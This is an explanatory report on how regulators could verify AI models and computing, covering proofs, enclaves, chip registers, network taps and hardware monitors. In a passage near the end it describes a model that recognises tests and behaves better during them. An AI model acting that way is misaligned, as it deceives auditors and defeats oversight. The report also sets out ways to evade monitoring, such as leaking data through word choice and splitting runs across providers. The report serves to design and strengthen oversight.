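| Weights compressed to 4 bits | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Slight fine-tuning | Yes | Difficult | Not tested |
| A new system prompt | Yes, if it is in the manifest | Yes, unless the edit is small | Only if the verifier knows the whole input |
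| A filter switched off | Yes, if the filter runs in the enclave | Only by replaying the filter too | No |
| A few answers altered | Yes, if the user's app checks | Only if they are in the sample | Small changes usually pass |

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing models in use. Fifteen already have some basis in commercial products, but most of these, such as billing records and limits on the number of requests, measure or restrict use. Anthropic and Google also sign parts of a model's reasoning, but only so that their own systems can recognise it later. Outsiders can't use these signatures to check which model answered.

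Ansari estimates that zero-knowledge proofs and signed certificates for each answer are both about five to ten years away. The estimate for certificates looks too cautious for models that fit in an enclave, since Chantasantitam and colleagues have already built a prototype that attests chat sessions on chips that anyone can buy. The estimate for proofs dates from September 2026, two months before FlashProve.

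Ansari finds none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the model itself and is determined to cheat. The ratings are mainly one person's judgment. A second reviewer rated seven of them, agreed on five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

### What users' privacy requires

Replay requires a record of users' questions and the model's answers, which may contain medical or legal secrets. According to Ansari, OpenAI by default keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse, but customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. A regulator that insisted on replaying those customers' conversations would take that protection away. The regulator could instead use its own questions or conversations from users who had agreed. If it needs a sample of ordinary traffic, an enclave could replay the conversations and release only the average gap. Any public commitment to a conversation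 should include a long random number, since many questions are short enough to guess.

Attested serving gives users more privacy because the company can't read their questions, but this also means its staff can't look for people who are trying to build a weapon. Automatic filters would have to run inside the enclave, and the manifest should list what they may report, to whom and when. Users could then read the rules before they type anything.

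An enclave doesn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) considers a doctor who queries a private database of patients' notes through a model. The enclave hides the notes from the company that runs the server, but the model might still repeat details the doctor isn't entitled to see. Duddu and He train the model to resist this and add a monitor that rewords suspicious answers, which lowered the model's scores on other tasks by less than six percentage points. If a company adds such a monitor after an audit, users no longer get exactly the answers the auditor tested, so the manifest should include the monitor too.

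## How could a regulator detect computing that was never reported?

A regulator could detect a large unreported training run mainly by tracking the hardware it would need. The regulator could already do this using cloud companies' records and inspections of data centres. Devices that fingerprint everything entering and leaving an AI data centre are still at the design stage, and AI chips with a built-in monitor are probably at least five years from wide use.

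Proofs, replay and attestation can't detect unreported computing, because none of them shows whether the developer's list of declared runs is complete. Baker and colleagues divide the problem of completeness into two tasks. The verifier has to account for all the computing in the data centres it knows about and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

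### How much hardware does a hidden run need?

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, on 10,000 modern chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would take

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips it would take more than nine months, and with 100 chips about eight years. A developer in a hurry therefore needs thousands of chips. At roughly 700 watts each, 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling, as much as several thousand homes. Older chips are easier to get but harder to hide, since the developer would need 30,000 if they were a third as fast.

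A data centre that the regulator already knows about is a better hiding place. A company with 100,000 declared chips could do the whole run in a month on 10,000 of them, and the building would look the same from outside.

Counting hardware may not reveal smaller training runs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pre-training, and that developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. Developers can also spread a run over many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the sites exchanged data only every 38 minutes. Ansari's sources do not establish whether this method can scale to the largest models. If it can, a regulator that monitors only large computing sites will miss some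 large runs.

### Counting chips and customers

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill for them. The run above would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would send a warning when a customer reached a set fraction of the threshold. If the fraction were a tenth, the warning would come at about 690,000 chip-hours. The company wouldn't have to look at the customer's data or code, which largely answers the objection that such monitoring is surveillance.

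A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the run among 20 providers, so that each saw only 5% of it. To catch this, a regulator would have to combine the providers' reports, and providers would have to find out who actually controls each account, as banks do. A developer that owns its data centres has no provider to report it.

A chip register would cover those developers too. Each advanced chip would get a unique number at the factory, and its owner would report when it was sold, moved or scrapped. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors could check the register with small random samples. If an owner had registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 30 chips chosen at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.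 The inspectors would have to come at short notice, before the owner could bring the chips back.

Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Location records might have shown whether the Blackwell chips whose fingerprint appeared in Chinese models were in China or abroad.

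Old and smuggled chips are the main weakness of a register. A regulator could require owners to register the chips they already have and compare the total with manufacturers' sales, but even a small gap matters. If manufacturers had sold a million chips and owners could account for 97% of them (invented figures), the missing 30,000 could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP every ten days. Customs data can help investigators identify the countries that smuggled chips pass through, but investigators can't use it to find every chip.

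### Does the total add up?

In a known data centre, the verifier can compare the declared work with the amount of computing the machines did. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that amount with power meters and other sensors outside the chips. The estimate has to be quite precise. In 30 days, 100,000 chips at the rate above perform about 10²⁶ operations, so a 10% error would leave room for a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations. A developer could also hide computing by claiming that its declared work ran inefficiently. Baker and colleagues therefore list predicting a job's efficiency and power use among the unsolved problems.

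Electrical and network data can also suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software using such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise it. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs flagged could be false alarms if unreported training is rare. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs are unreported training and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others.

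As of April 2026, Ansari had found no systematic test of this software against developers who disguise their training. Researchers are now studying more detailed signals. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) considers the physical traces that chips give off as they work, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200. The second paper also cites a set of recordings that includes training hidden among answers to users, which is the kind of case a regulator would need to test.

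### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A hidden run is of little use to its owner unless its output, such as the new model's weights or answers, leaves the data centre. A network tap on every cable leaving the building could make this difficult. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that the upfront cost of such taps would be less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. The cables between the chips carry far more data and are harder to tap.

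Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, set out a detailed design for the outside cables. It would work like this:

1. All traffic passes through a device at the edge of the data centre. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as freely chosen port numbers, and sends packets on at fixed times so that their timing can't carry one either.
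2. The device hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. The company stores the contents.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The company has to supply the matching contents to a secure facility, along with the users' questions that led to them.
5. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same output and the same hash.

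Nobody has built the whole device yet, but most of its parts exist. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading. The researchers' software simulation handled only about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They expect specialised hardware to reach that speed.

Storage looks affordable. If 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token travels in a 200-byte message, the company has to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the disks would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate is deliberately high, because companies could pack and compress the data much better.

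The effect on users' privacy worries me more than the cost. The hashes are a small risk, because hashing 100 packets together makes the contents too long to guess. The larger risk is the company's archive, which would contain everything its users wrote, including messages it had promised not to keep. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing its random samples every week and letting the company delete the rest. The archive would shrink to about 24 petabytes, but nobody could check the deleted traffic if a suspicion arose later.

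A dishonest company could also hide data in the model's answers. Replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, so the company could sometimes choose a different word and use the choice as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips at full capacity, that adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. If companies made their models' answers exactly repeatable, as some software now allows, they could close most of this gap. Repeatable arithmetic would therefore help with hidden runs as well as with replay and proofs of declared ones.

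### Random challenges as a deterrent

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, makes the tap part of a complete inspection system. The 2026 working draft, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, is meant for rival states, but its reasoning about deterrence also applies to companies. Someone who wants to cheat in secret can't afford to be caught even once. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

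chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

If a hidden run were worth €200 million to a company and the penalty were €1 billion (invented figures), a detection chance of just over 20% would be enough to deter the company. If one record in a thousand is false, about 225 random checks give that chance of finding a false one, and 3,000 give a 95% chance. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so the cost of checking can stay low. Cankaya's target for the whole system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

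Random checks can't catch a developer that lists 10,000 chips as idle while using them to train a hidden model, because the developer has declared no output for the verifier to replay. A power meter could catch this, because busy chips use much more electricity than idle ones.

Cankaya suggests testing the chips' memory as well. The verifier fills all of it with random numbers, then asks for some of them back under a strict time limit. A machine reads its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, but fetching the numbers from another machine adds one or two microseconds. If every answer arrives in time, the memory was full and had no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. The chips can't do other work during the test, so the verifier would use it sparingly. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody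 has shown that the timing can reliably tell one server's memory from another's.

A cheat could also bypass the taps by sending data through radio waves or the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could realistically keep such hidden channels below about a kilobit a second. At that speed, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But a token of text needs at most about 17 bits, so the same channel could carry almost 60 tokens a second. The limit would stop a developer from removing a secretly trained model, but not from using it inside the data centre and sending out its output.

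### A monitor beside every chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second chip, called a guarantee processor, that monitors it. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned three reports on the idea, beginning with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. According to Ansari, the guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip, counts the operations and signs the record. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

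Combined with a register, these counts would solve much of the completeness problem. If the register listed 100,000 chips, the regulator would expect 100,000 signed counts every week and could compare their sum with the declared work. If a count were missing, the regulator would know which chip to look for.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, argues for adding such hardware because proofs in software alone require far too much computation for AI and because there are many cheap ways to defeat monitoring that doesn't start in the hardware. FlashProve has since weakened the first argument for single answers, though not for training, and the second argument still holds.

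Ansari found no working prototype in April 2026 and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the new chips to spread. On that schedule, they would be common in late 2031 at the earliest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers fitting hardware to existing chips or changing only their firmware or software, which could help with chips already in use.

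The enclosure doesn't have to resist every attack. Ansari expects a state's laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but not thousands. A hidden flaw built in at the factory is more dangerous because it would affect a whole production run.

A guarantee processor could also enforce rules by refusing to run a job without a licence, but this would let whoever issues the licences shut down another country's chips. Some designs would require most of a group of governments to consent. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement. I think a regulator that only wants to detect hidden runs would do better to leave out the off switch, since counting doesn't need it and it would provoke the strongest opposition.

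### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent kinds of evidence. They count FlexHEG as a strong form of network tap.

| Layer | How it could reveal a hidden run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own log shows undeclared work | The verifier may not trust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | The traffic doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
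| Power meters and other sensors | The chips did more work than declared | Unsolved technical problems; the analysis probably needs separate trusted machines |
| Whistleblowers | An employee reports the run | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' accounts conflict | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spying or intercepted messages reveal the run | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

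Layers that watch the same hiding place reinforce one another. If taps, power meters and whistleblowers each had an independent 40% chance of revealing a run in a known data centre (invented figures), the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

Taps and meters can't be used at a building the verifier doesn't know about, so it has to rely on the chip register, intelligence and people. A site with 10,000 chips needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, so quite a few people will know about it. If 50 people knew and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. In practice, their decisions wouldn't be independent, because a developer would choose loyal staff and could frighten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues consider the verification layers that rely on people to be the most readily available.

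### What only rival states need

A national regulator can order a company to keep records, send inspectors and ask a court to punish lies. It can buy its own taps and sensors, seal them and have its staff check the seals. The developer has some legal protection if an official steals its secrets. But two rival states have no court above them, and each may suspect the other of tampering with any chip used for the inspection. Cankaya notes that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal.

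Cankaya therefore avoids any chip that both sides have to trust. The verifier builds the tap, and a glass splitter on its output cable gives the other state a copy of everything the tap sends. That state calculates the same hashes itself and confirms that the tap sends nothing else. The facility that examines the selected traffic contains at least three sets of machines from different supply chains, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Every set gets the same data, and a verdict leaves the facility only if all of them agree. The two states have to jointly inspect only simple optical parts, the enclosures and the cabling.

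The table shows which mechanisms each case calls for. The ratings of readiness are Ansari's, from April 2026, except in the last row.

| Mechanism | National regulator | Rival states | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer records | Very useful | Little use, because a state could have them falsified | Available |
| Inspections of data centres | Can order them | Need a treaty | Available |
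| Power monitoring | Useful as a rough check | Important | Available for rough checks |
| Chip register | Useful | Important | Near term |
| Guarantee processors | Helpful but not essential | Important | Needs research |
| Taps and audit rooms without shared trust | Not needed | Essential if they trust no common chip | Design only |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also see the most distinctive advantages of guarantee processors in agreements between states. A national agency doesn't have to wait for these processors.

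The European Commission falls between the two cases. It has courts and can fine companies, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American consent. It could ask for signed chip counts or tap records from abroad as a condition of selling a model in Europe, though it would need new legal powers to require them routinely.

### Fraud or a fault?

A check may fail because of a hidden run, a bug in the checking software or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a chip. Cankaya points out that deterrence suffers if a cheat can blame every failed check on a malfunction, but that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. If one honest check in 10,000 failed by accident (an invented figure), a verifier running 3,000 checks a day would get a false alarm about every three days.

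A regulator can rule out some innocent causes of a failed check by repeating it on different machines. It can also look at where failures occur. Random faults should be scattered, while a month-long hidden run would probably cause failures on the same group of chips day after day. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the usual rate of false alarms before the system goes into use, and to agree on steps for disclosing more and more evidence until they can tell whether an anomaly came from error or malice. The draft doesn't specify those steps.

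Detecting unreported computing is easier for a national regulator, which can demand a company's logs and question its engineers. It can also punish a refusal to cooperate without proving what the company was hiding. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors treat such a refusal as a sign of a violation, and that a rule could make it a violation in itself. A regulator could treat missing records the same way. In Cankaya's system, a company that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check, whatever the reason.

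## Which legal requirements can be turned into statements that can be proved?

A developer can prove that it met a legal duty if the duty can be expressed as a calculation on data that the developer has cryptographically committed to. Limits on compute, lists of approved data, test scores and differences in results between groups can all be expressed this way, though most of these calculations don't capture everything the law requires. A duty to mitigate risks "adequately" can't be expressed this way, because people have to decide what is adequate.

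A proof settles only an exact statement, so someone has to translate the law first. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the general form of such a statement as

C(x, w) = y,

where C is the calculation, x the public inputs, w the secrets and y the public result. For a test score, x might contain commitments to the model and the questions, w the weights and the questions themselves, and y the score. If the translator leaves part of the duty out of C, the proof doesn't cover that part, however good the cryptography is.

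### Five duties

| Legal duty | Statement to prove | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Training stayed below a computing threshold | The operations in all recorded steps add up to less than 10²⁵ | Work that the developer didn't record |
| Every training item came from an approved set | Each item matches an entry in a committed list | Whether the items on the list deserved approval |
| A named test gave a given score | The committed model answered 14 of the 200 committed questions correctly | Whether the test was any good |
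| Approval rates of two groups differ by at most five points | The two rates, calculated from committed decisions, are that close | Other kinds of unfairness; people outside the data |
| Risks were adequately mitigated | None for the whole duty | The meaning of "adequately" |

The computing threshold is the easiest requirement to turn into a provable statement. A proof can include a running total of operations, as Peigné and colleagues propose, and adding whole numbers requires no interpretation. Deciding which operations to count does. European rules count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data as well as the main training run, so the statement has to cover several computing jobs. If a developer trains three models on the same synthetic text, someone has to decide whether all the computation used to generate it counts toward each model, or only a third. Even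 a perfect proof that a model falls below the threshold wouldn't settle its legal status, because the Commission can still classify it as a systemic-risk model.

A multiple-choice score also translates exactly into a statement that can be proved. The calculation runs the model on the questions, compares the answers with a committed answer key and counts the matches. If another model marks longer answers, a proof can show which mark it gave but not whether the mark was right.

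Most proofs also apply to a whole-number version of the model rather than the original. Scaramuzza and colleagues estimate that this introduces an error of up to one part in a thousand, and say the audit's designer should check that it is too small to matter legally. Suppose a bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.6. The original model might give an applicant 0.6003 and the whole-number version 0.5998, so the proof would show a refusal for someone the bank accepted.

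The fourth duty needs a little algebra. If the bank approved a₁ of n₁ applicants in one group and a₂ of n₂ in the other, the rates differ by at most five percentage points when

|a₁ ÷ n₁ − a₂ ÷ n₂| ≤ 0.05.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the translator multiplies out the fractions:

20 × |a₁ × n₂ − a₂ × n₁| ≤ n₁ × n₂.

If the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in the first group and 280 of 500 in the second, the left side is 400,000 and the right side is 500,000, so the bank passes. The proof must also show that the committed model made these decisions about the committed applicants. Otherwise the bank could enter any four numbers that pass the test.

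The algebra is exact, but equal approval rates are only one definition of fairness. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 in the first group and 400 in the second would repay a loan. A model that approved exactly those people would fail, because its approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. A model that approved the 500 safest applicants in each group would pass, but it would reject 100 people in the first group who would have repaid and accept 100 in the second who would not. Another measure, equalised odds, compares approval rates between the groups separately for those who would repay and those who would not. Only the first model satisfies it. A legislature has to choose between the two measures, and the choice affects what data the bank needs, because equalised odds depends on who would repay, which nobody observes for rejected applicants.

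Cryptographic tools can check either measure. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system by Toreini and colleagues that checks both using encrypted contributions from more than 1,000 participants. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree, a simple kind of model, under fairness constraints without revealing the model or the training data. But a constraint on training doesn't guarantee that the gap will be the same among next year's applicants.

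The fifth duty is hard to turn into a provable statement because "adequately" depends on how bad the harm would be, what better protection would cost and which risks nobody has thought of yet. A developer could prove parts of the duty, for instance that a committed filter blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous test prompts. A legislature could make the whole duty provable by defining 99% on that test as adequate, but that would change the duty and give developers a reason to improve their filters only on prompts like those in the test.

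### Proving where the training data came from

Compliance with the second duty is harder to prove than it looks. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. Giving the records to an auditor could itself break European data protection law, which restricts their use to the purposes for which the bank collected them. An ordinary proof of training doesn't help, because the company could commit to the stolen records and then truthfully prove that it trained on them correctly.

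Sharma therefore joins a proof of training to a zero-knowledge set. Like a Merkle tree, a zero-knowledge set commits to many items at once. It can also prove that an item is *absent*, and neither kind of proof reveals anything about the other items. The protocol runs like this:

1. The bank turns each customer record into a 48-byte key that depends only on the record's contents. It commits to all the keys and publishes the commitment.
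2. Before training, the company publishes two sets of commitments to its own table of data. One has a commitment for each column, such as age or credit limit, and the other has one for each row, which describes one customer.
3. The company trains the model and uses sumcheck to prove that it calculated each step correctly from the columns.
4. The bank works out the key for each of the company's rows from the published row commitments. For every row, it sends the auditor a proof that the key is in its set or a proof that it isn't.
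5. The auditor checks both sets of proofs and ends up with a list of the rows that match the bank's records.

The auditor learns only whether each row matches, and doesn't see any customer's details or which rows the company used in which training step. But the protocol makes the model's weights public. That may be acceptable for a small credit model, but the developer of a leading AI model would refuse to publish its weights.

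Sharma designed the protocol to expose forbidden data. A regulator could instead put approved records in the set and require every row to match. This would probably be safer, because the keys match only if the records are identical. A thief who changed each stolen credit limit by one dollar would get different keys, and the bank would truthfully prove that none of the rows was in its set. With an approved list, the altered rows would fail the check. Honest companies could fail too, for example if they rescaled the numbers differently from whoever compiled the list.

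Because the keys depend only on a record's contents, someone could also guess a record and check the guess against the published row commitments, as with a bare hash. Sharma considers this a real concern for data with few possible values and suggests mixing in random numbers. But the bank and the company have to arrive at the same key independently, so they would need a way to use the same random number for the same customer.

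### A missing equation and a missing link

The Delft protocol covers only linear and logistic regression, two simple methods that give each column a weight and add up the results. Even for these, the first set of checks was incomplete. In linear regression, the correction to the weight of column j is proportional to

gⱼ = Σ eᵢ × xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is customer i's value in that column, eᵢ is the model's error for that customer (the prediction minus the true value), and the sum runs over the customers in the training step. The verifier checked that the company had added up this sum correctly from its committed errors. It didn't check that those were the model's real errors.

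Suppose the model predicted 0.7 for a customer whose true value was 1, an error of −0.3. A dishonest company could have committed to an error of +0.3 instead, pushed the weights in the wrong direction and still passed. By inventing enough errors, it could have moved the weights almost anywhere and still appeared to prove that the model had learned from the committed data. Sharma found the flaw and added a check that the committed errors equal the predictions minus the committed true values. The verifier compares them at a random point, as in sumcheck, so a false set of errors has a negligible chance of passing.

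The duty in this case was purely arithmetic, but the translation still left out an equation. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore needs software to check the proof and independent experts to review the equations.

The protocol has a second gap. The training proof uses the column commitments and the membership check uses the row commitments, but the protocol doesn't ensure that both describe the same table. A company could train on one dataset and present the rows of another, and both checks would pass. Until this gap is closed, the protocol can't prove that a company willing to cheat this way has met the second duty. Sharma acknowledges the problem and lists a proof linking the two sets of commitments as the first item of future work.

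The tests used credit card data from a Taiwanese bank, with 23 columns. In one test, the company's table had 4,096 rows, and between 5% and 100% of them came from the bank's data. The auditor identified all of these rows and flagged no others. But Sharma didn't test any forged proofs, so only the mathematical argument supports the security claim. The training proofs covered at most 256 rows, and Sharma estimates that proving 100 training steps on all 30,000 customers would take about ten hours.

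Other researchers have given up some of this detail to work with larger models. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority such as a hospital certifies a dataset, and a language model's answers come with proofs that link them to that dataset. Sharma describes a system of this kind that handles models with up to 8 billion weights and adds less than 3.3 seconds. It can't show whether the data included a particular record, and it doesn't check the individual training steps.

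ZkAudit, which Scaramuzza and colleagues also discuss, lets auditors decide what to check after a model has been trained. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can then request the result of any calculation on them, such as a search for copyrighted works. This suits regulation well because a regulator could turn a new legal duty into a calculation years after training and still apply it to the old commitments. ZkAudit's examples are an image classifier and a recommendation system, both far smaller than today's leading models.

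### ZKMLOps and ZKAP

ZKMLOps, a framework by Scaramuzza and colleagues, organises the work around a proof, an idea that first appeared in a survey, *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025). The company's engineers first write a specification that states the audit's purpose, the model and the stage of its life being audited, and the proof system they chose, with its weaknesses. Software then guides the audit through four steps: preparing the calculation, exchanging keys, producing the proof and checking it.

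In one example, a bank has to show an auditing company that its credit scores came from the approved model and approved inputs. The proof includes a hash of the model, in the form that the proof system uses, and the Merkle root of the approved inputs. If the bank changed the model or used an input outside the approved set, the proof would fail.

The bank is imaginary, but the software works and has been tested on a single Apple computer. It proved individual outputs of models ranging from 110 weights to 3.5 million, taking about half a second for the smallest model and about eight seconds for the largest. Audits of fairness and robustness, and trials with real companies, are planned but have not yet been done.

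The paper's two versions show how easily a specification can go wrong. In the first, from October 2025, Scaramuzza and colleagues listed the bank's proof system as safe against quantum computers and as having a "transparent" setup, meaning that it doesn't depend on secret numbers that someone could keep and use to forge proofs. The revised version corrects both entries, because the system has neither property. It also makes a more modest claim for the whole framework, describing its output as evidence that auditors can use when they decide whether a company complied, rather than as cryptographic proof of compliance.

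Radoslavov's *ZKAP* is more ambitious, but it is only a proposal. It would turn the measurable duties in the EU's AI Act and cybersecurity directive (NIS2) into equations. Every use of a model would create a record that nobody could alter. Regulators would receive proofs, typically smaller than 2 megabytes, that they could check in milliseconds.

Radoslavov, a lawyer, says that there is no working prototype and that no independent experts have reviewed the design. Radoslavov estimates that the remaining engineering would take about seven months, and patent applications already cover the design. The promised figures look optimistic for large language models, since FlashProve's proofs are much larger and take seconds to check. The proposal is more convincing about its limits. It leaves reasonableness, proportionality and legitimate interest to human interpretation, and it relies on people to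 decide how to turn each measurable duty into an equation.

### True statements about unsafe systems

A company could prove every provable statement in the table of duties and still sell a dangerous or unfair product, because it might choose convenient data or use a poor test. Suppose a bank's approval rates differ by 12 percentage points overall but by only three at one branch. The bank could commit to that branch's applicants and prove that the gap is below five points. A company could also test a filter only in English, where it blocks 990 of 1,000 dangerous prompts, even though it may let the same requests through in Portuguese.

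The hardest case is a system that behaves differently during a test. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which the company had programmed diesel engines to detect laboratory tests and change their performance. Volkswagen could still have validly proved that the approved software ran in the laboratory and that emissions stayed below the limit, because the approved software itself contained the cheat.

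An AI company could deceive an auditor in two ways. It could prove something about one model and run another, which Scaramuzza and colleagues call the *deployment integrity gap*. Attested serving can close that gap. It could also deploy the model that the auditor tested, if that model recognises tests and behaves better in them. The hashes would match and the attestation would be genuine, so the auditor would need a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. Cryptography can't make a test realistic, though it can keep one secret.

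Supporters of proofs can reply that proofs remove disputes about facts and leave judgement to people. In the ZKMLOps example, an auditor who accepts the proof still has to check where the approved inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches what the regulator requires, and whether the model in use is the committed one before issuing a certificate. If a developer reports 14 correct answers out of 200 on a weapons test, a proof settles whether the score is real, so both sides can discuss whether those were the right 200 questions.

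Much of the judgement comes before the proof, when someone chooses the data, the measure and the limit. If the developer makes those choices, it can favour itself, and the result will still look like neutral mathematics. The regulator should therefore make these choices itself, or at least approve them before the developer has seen any results. ZKMLOps allows for this, because in its example the regulator has validated the set of approved inputs.

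At the end of an audit, the ZKMLOps software returns either "compliant" or "non compliant", which is a broader conclusion than the proof supports. It would be more accurate to report that the model with this hash produced this credit score from an input on the approved list.

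## What would an agency need in order to use these tools?

An agency could begin with commitments, signatures and a public log, which need only a small technical team and ordinary computers. To use replay, enclaves or proofs, it would also need specialists who can write and attack the checking software, hardware that the regulated companies don't control, and a legal rule for what happens when a check fails. The specialists may be the hardest to find. In August 2026, IFP estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and called that count optimistic.

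### Work for cryptographers and security engineers

The specialists' first job is to write a threat model, an account of who might cheat, what they control and what the tool has to prevent. For example, a rule might require a company to sell the same model that it had tested. Comparing hashes would be enough against a careless company, but the engineers would have to add attested serving or replay against a dishonest one. The threat model also lists the assumptions behind each tool, such as that the chipmaker's signing keys are safe. If someone steals those keys, the agency can look up which past results it should no longer trust.

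Next, the engineers specify what companies must commit to, and by when. A schedule might look like this:

| Deadline | What the company commits to | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data list, code, settings, starting weights | Adjust the plan to fit the result |
| Every day of training | Saved weights and logs | Invent a history afterwards |
| Before an outside test | The exact version of the model | Pick a version after seeing the scores |
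| At release and after each change | The full manifest of the product | Change the product unnoticed |
| Within hours of an incident | The logs of the AI agents involved | Remove awkward entries |

The specification has to define even the order of the bytes. If two programs save a model's layers in different orders, or one adds the date to the file, the same weights will give two different hashes and an honest company will appear to have cheated.

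The agency should publish its checking software so that companies and outsiders can look for mistakes. It could also pay two teams to write the software separately from the same specification, then run both programs on thousands of valid and deliberately false records. Wherever the programs disagree, one has a bug or the specification is ambiguous. This comparison wouldn't have caught the missing equation in Sharma's protocol, because both teams would have left it out.

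Even a long public review can miss a fatal flaw. NIST spent 2016 to 2024 choosing cryptographic methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, had passed three rounds of review when two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core.

IFP proposes to find such flaws in AI verification by paying people to cheat. Its "adversarial grand challenge" would run like this:

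1. AI companies and governments describe the agreements they might one day want to verify.
2. Teams propose verification systems, and judges choose the best.
3. Each chosen team gets a budget and a small computing cluster, drawing less than a megawatt, and runs real AI work on it.
4. The teams make mock agreements about what their clusters may do.
5. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that prove another team broke one.

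A contest like this should expose ways of cheating that take few resources, though a system that survived it might still fail against a state. The main cost is hardware. One advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and IFP thinks an ideal cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions. It also suggests smaller prizes for well-defined problems, such as speeding up proofs, which wouldn't require the organisers to supply any machines.

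*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) points to FIPS 140, the US standard for products that encrypt data, as a model for AI standards. NIST has validated products against it since 1995, and federal purchasing built the market for validated products. Taylor, who set up the US centre that now tests AI models, wants federal agencies to buy AI in a similar way. Each system would come with evidence of which constraints someone had checked, how, and with how much uncertainty.

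Enclaves need a common standard as well. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes enclaves, responded to a British government consultation by asking for an attestation format that works across AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia chips. An agency could then check all attestations with the same software and switch suppliers more easily if one chip turned out to have a flaw.

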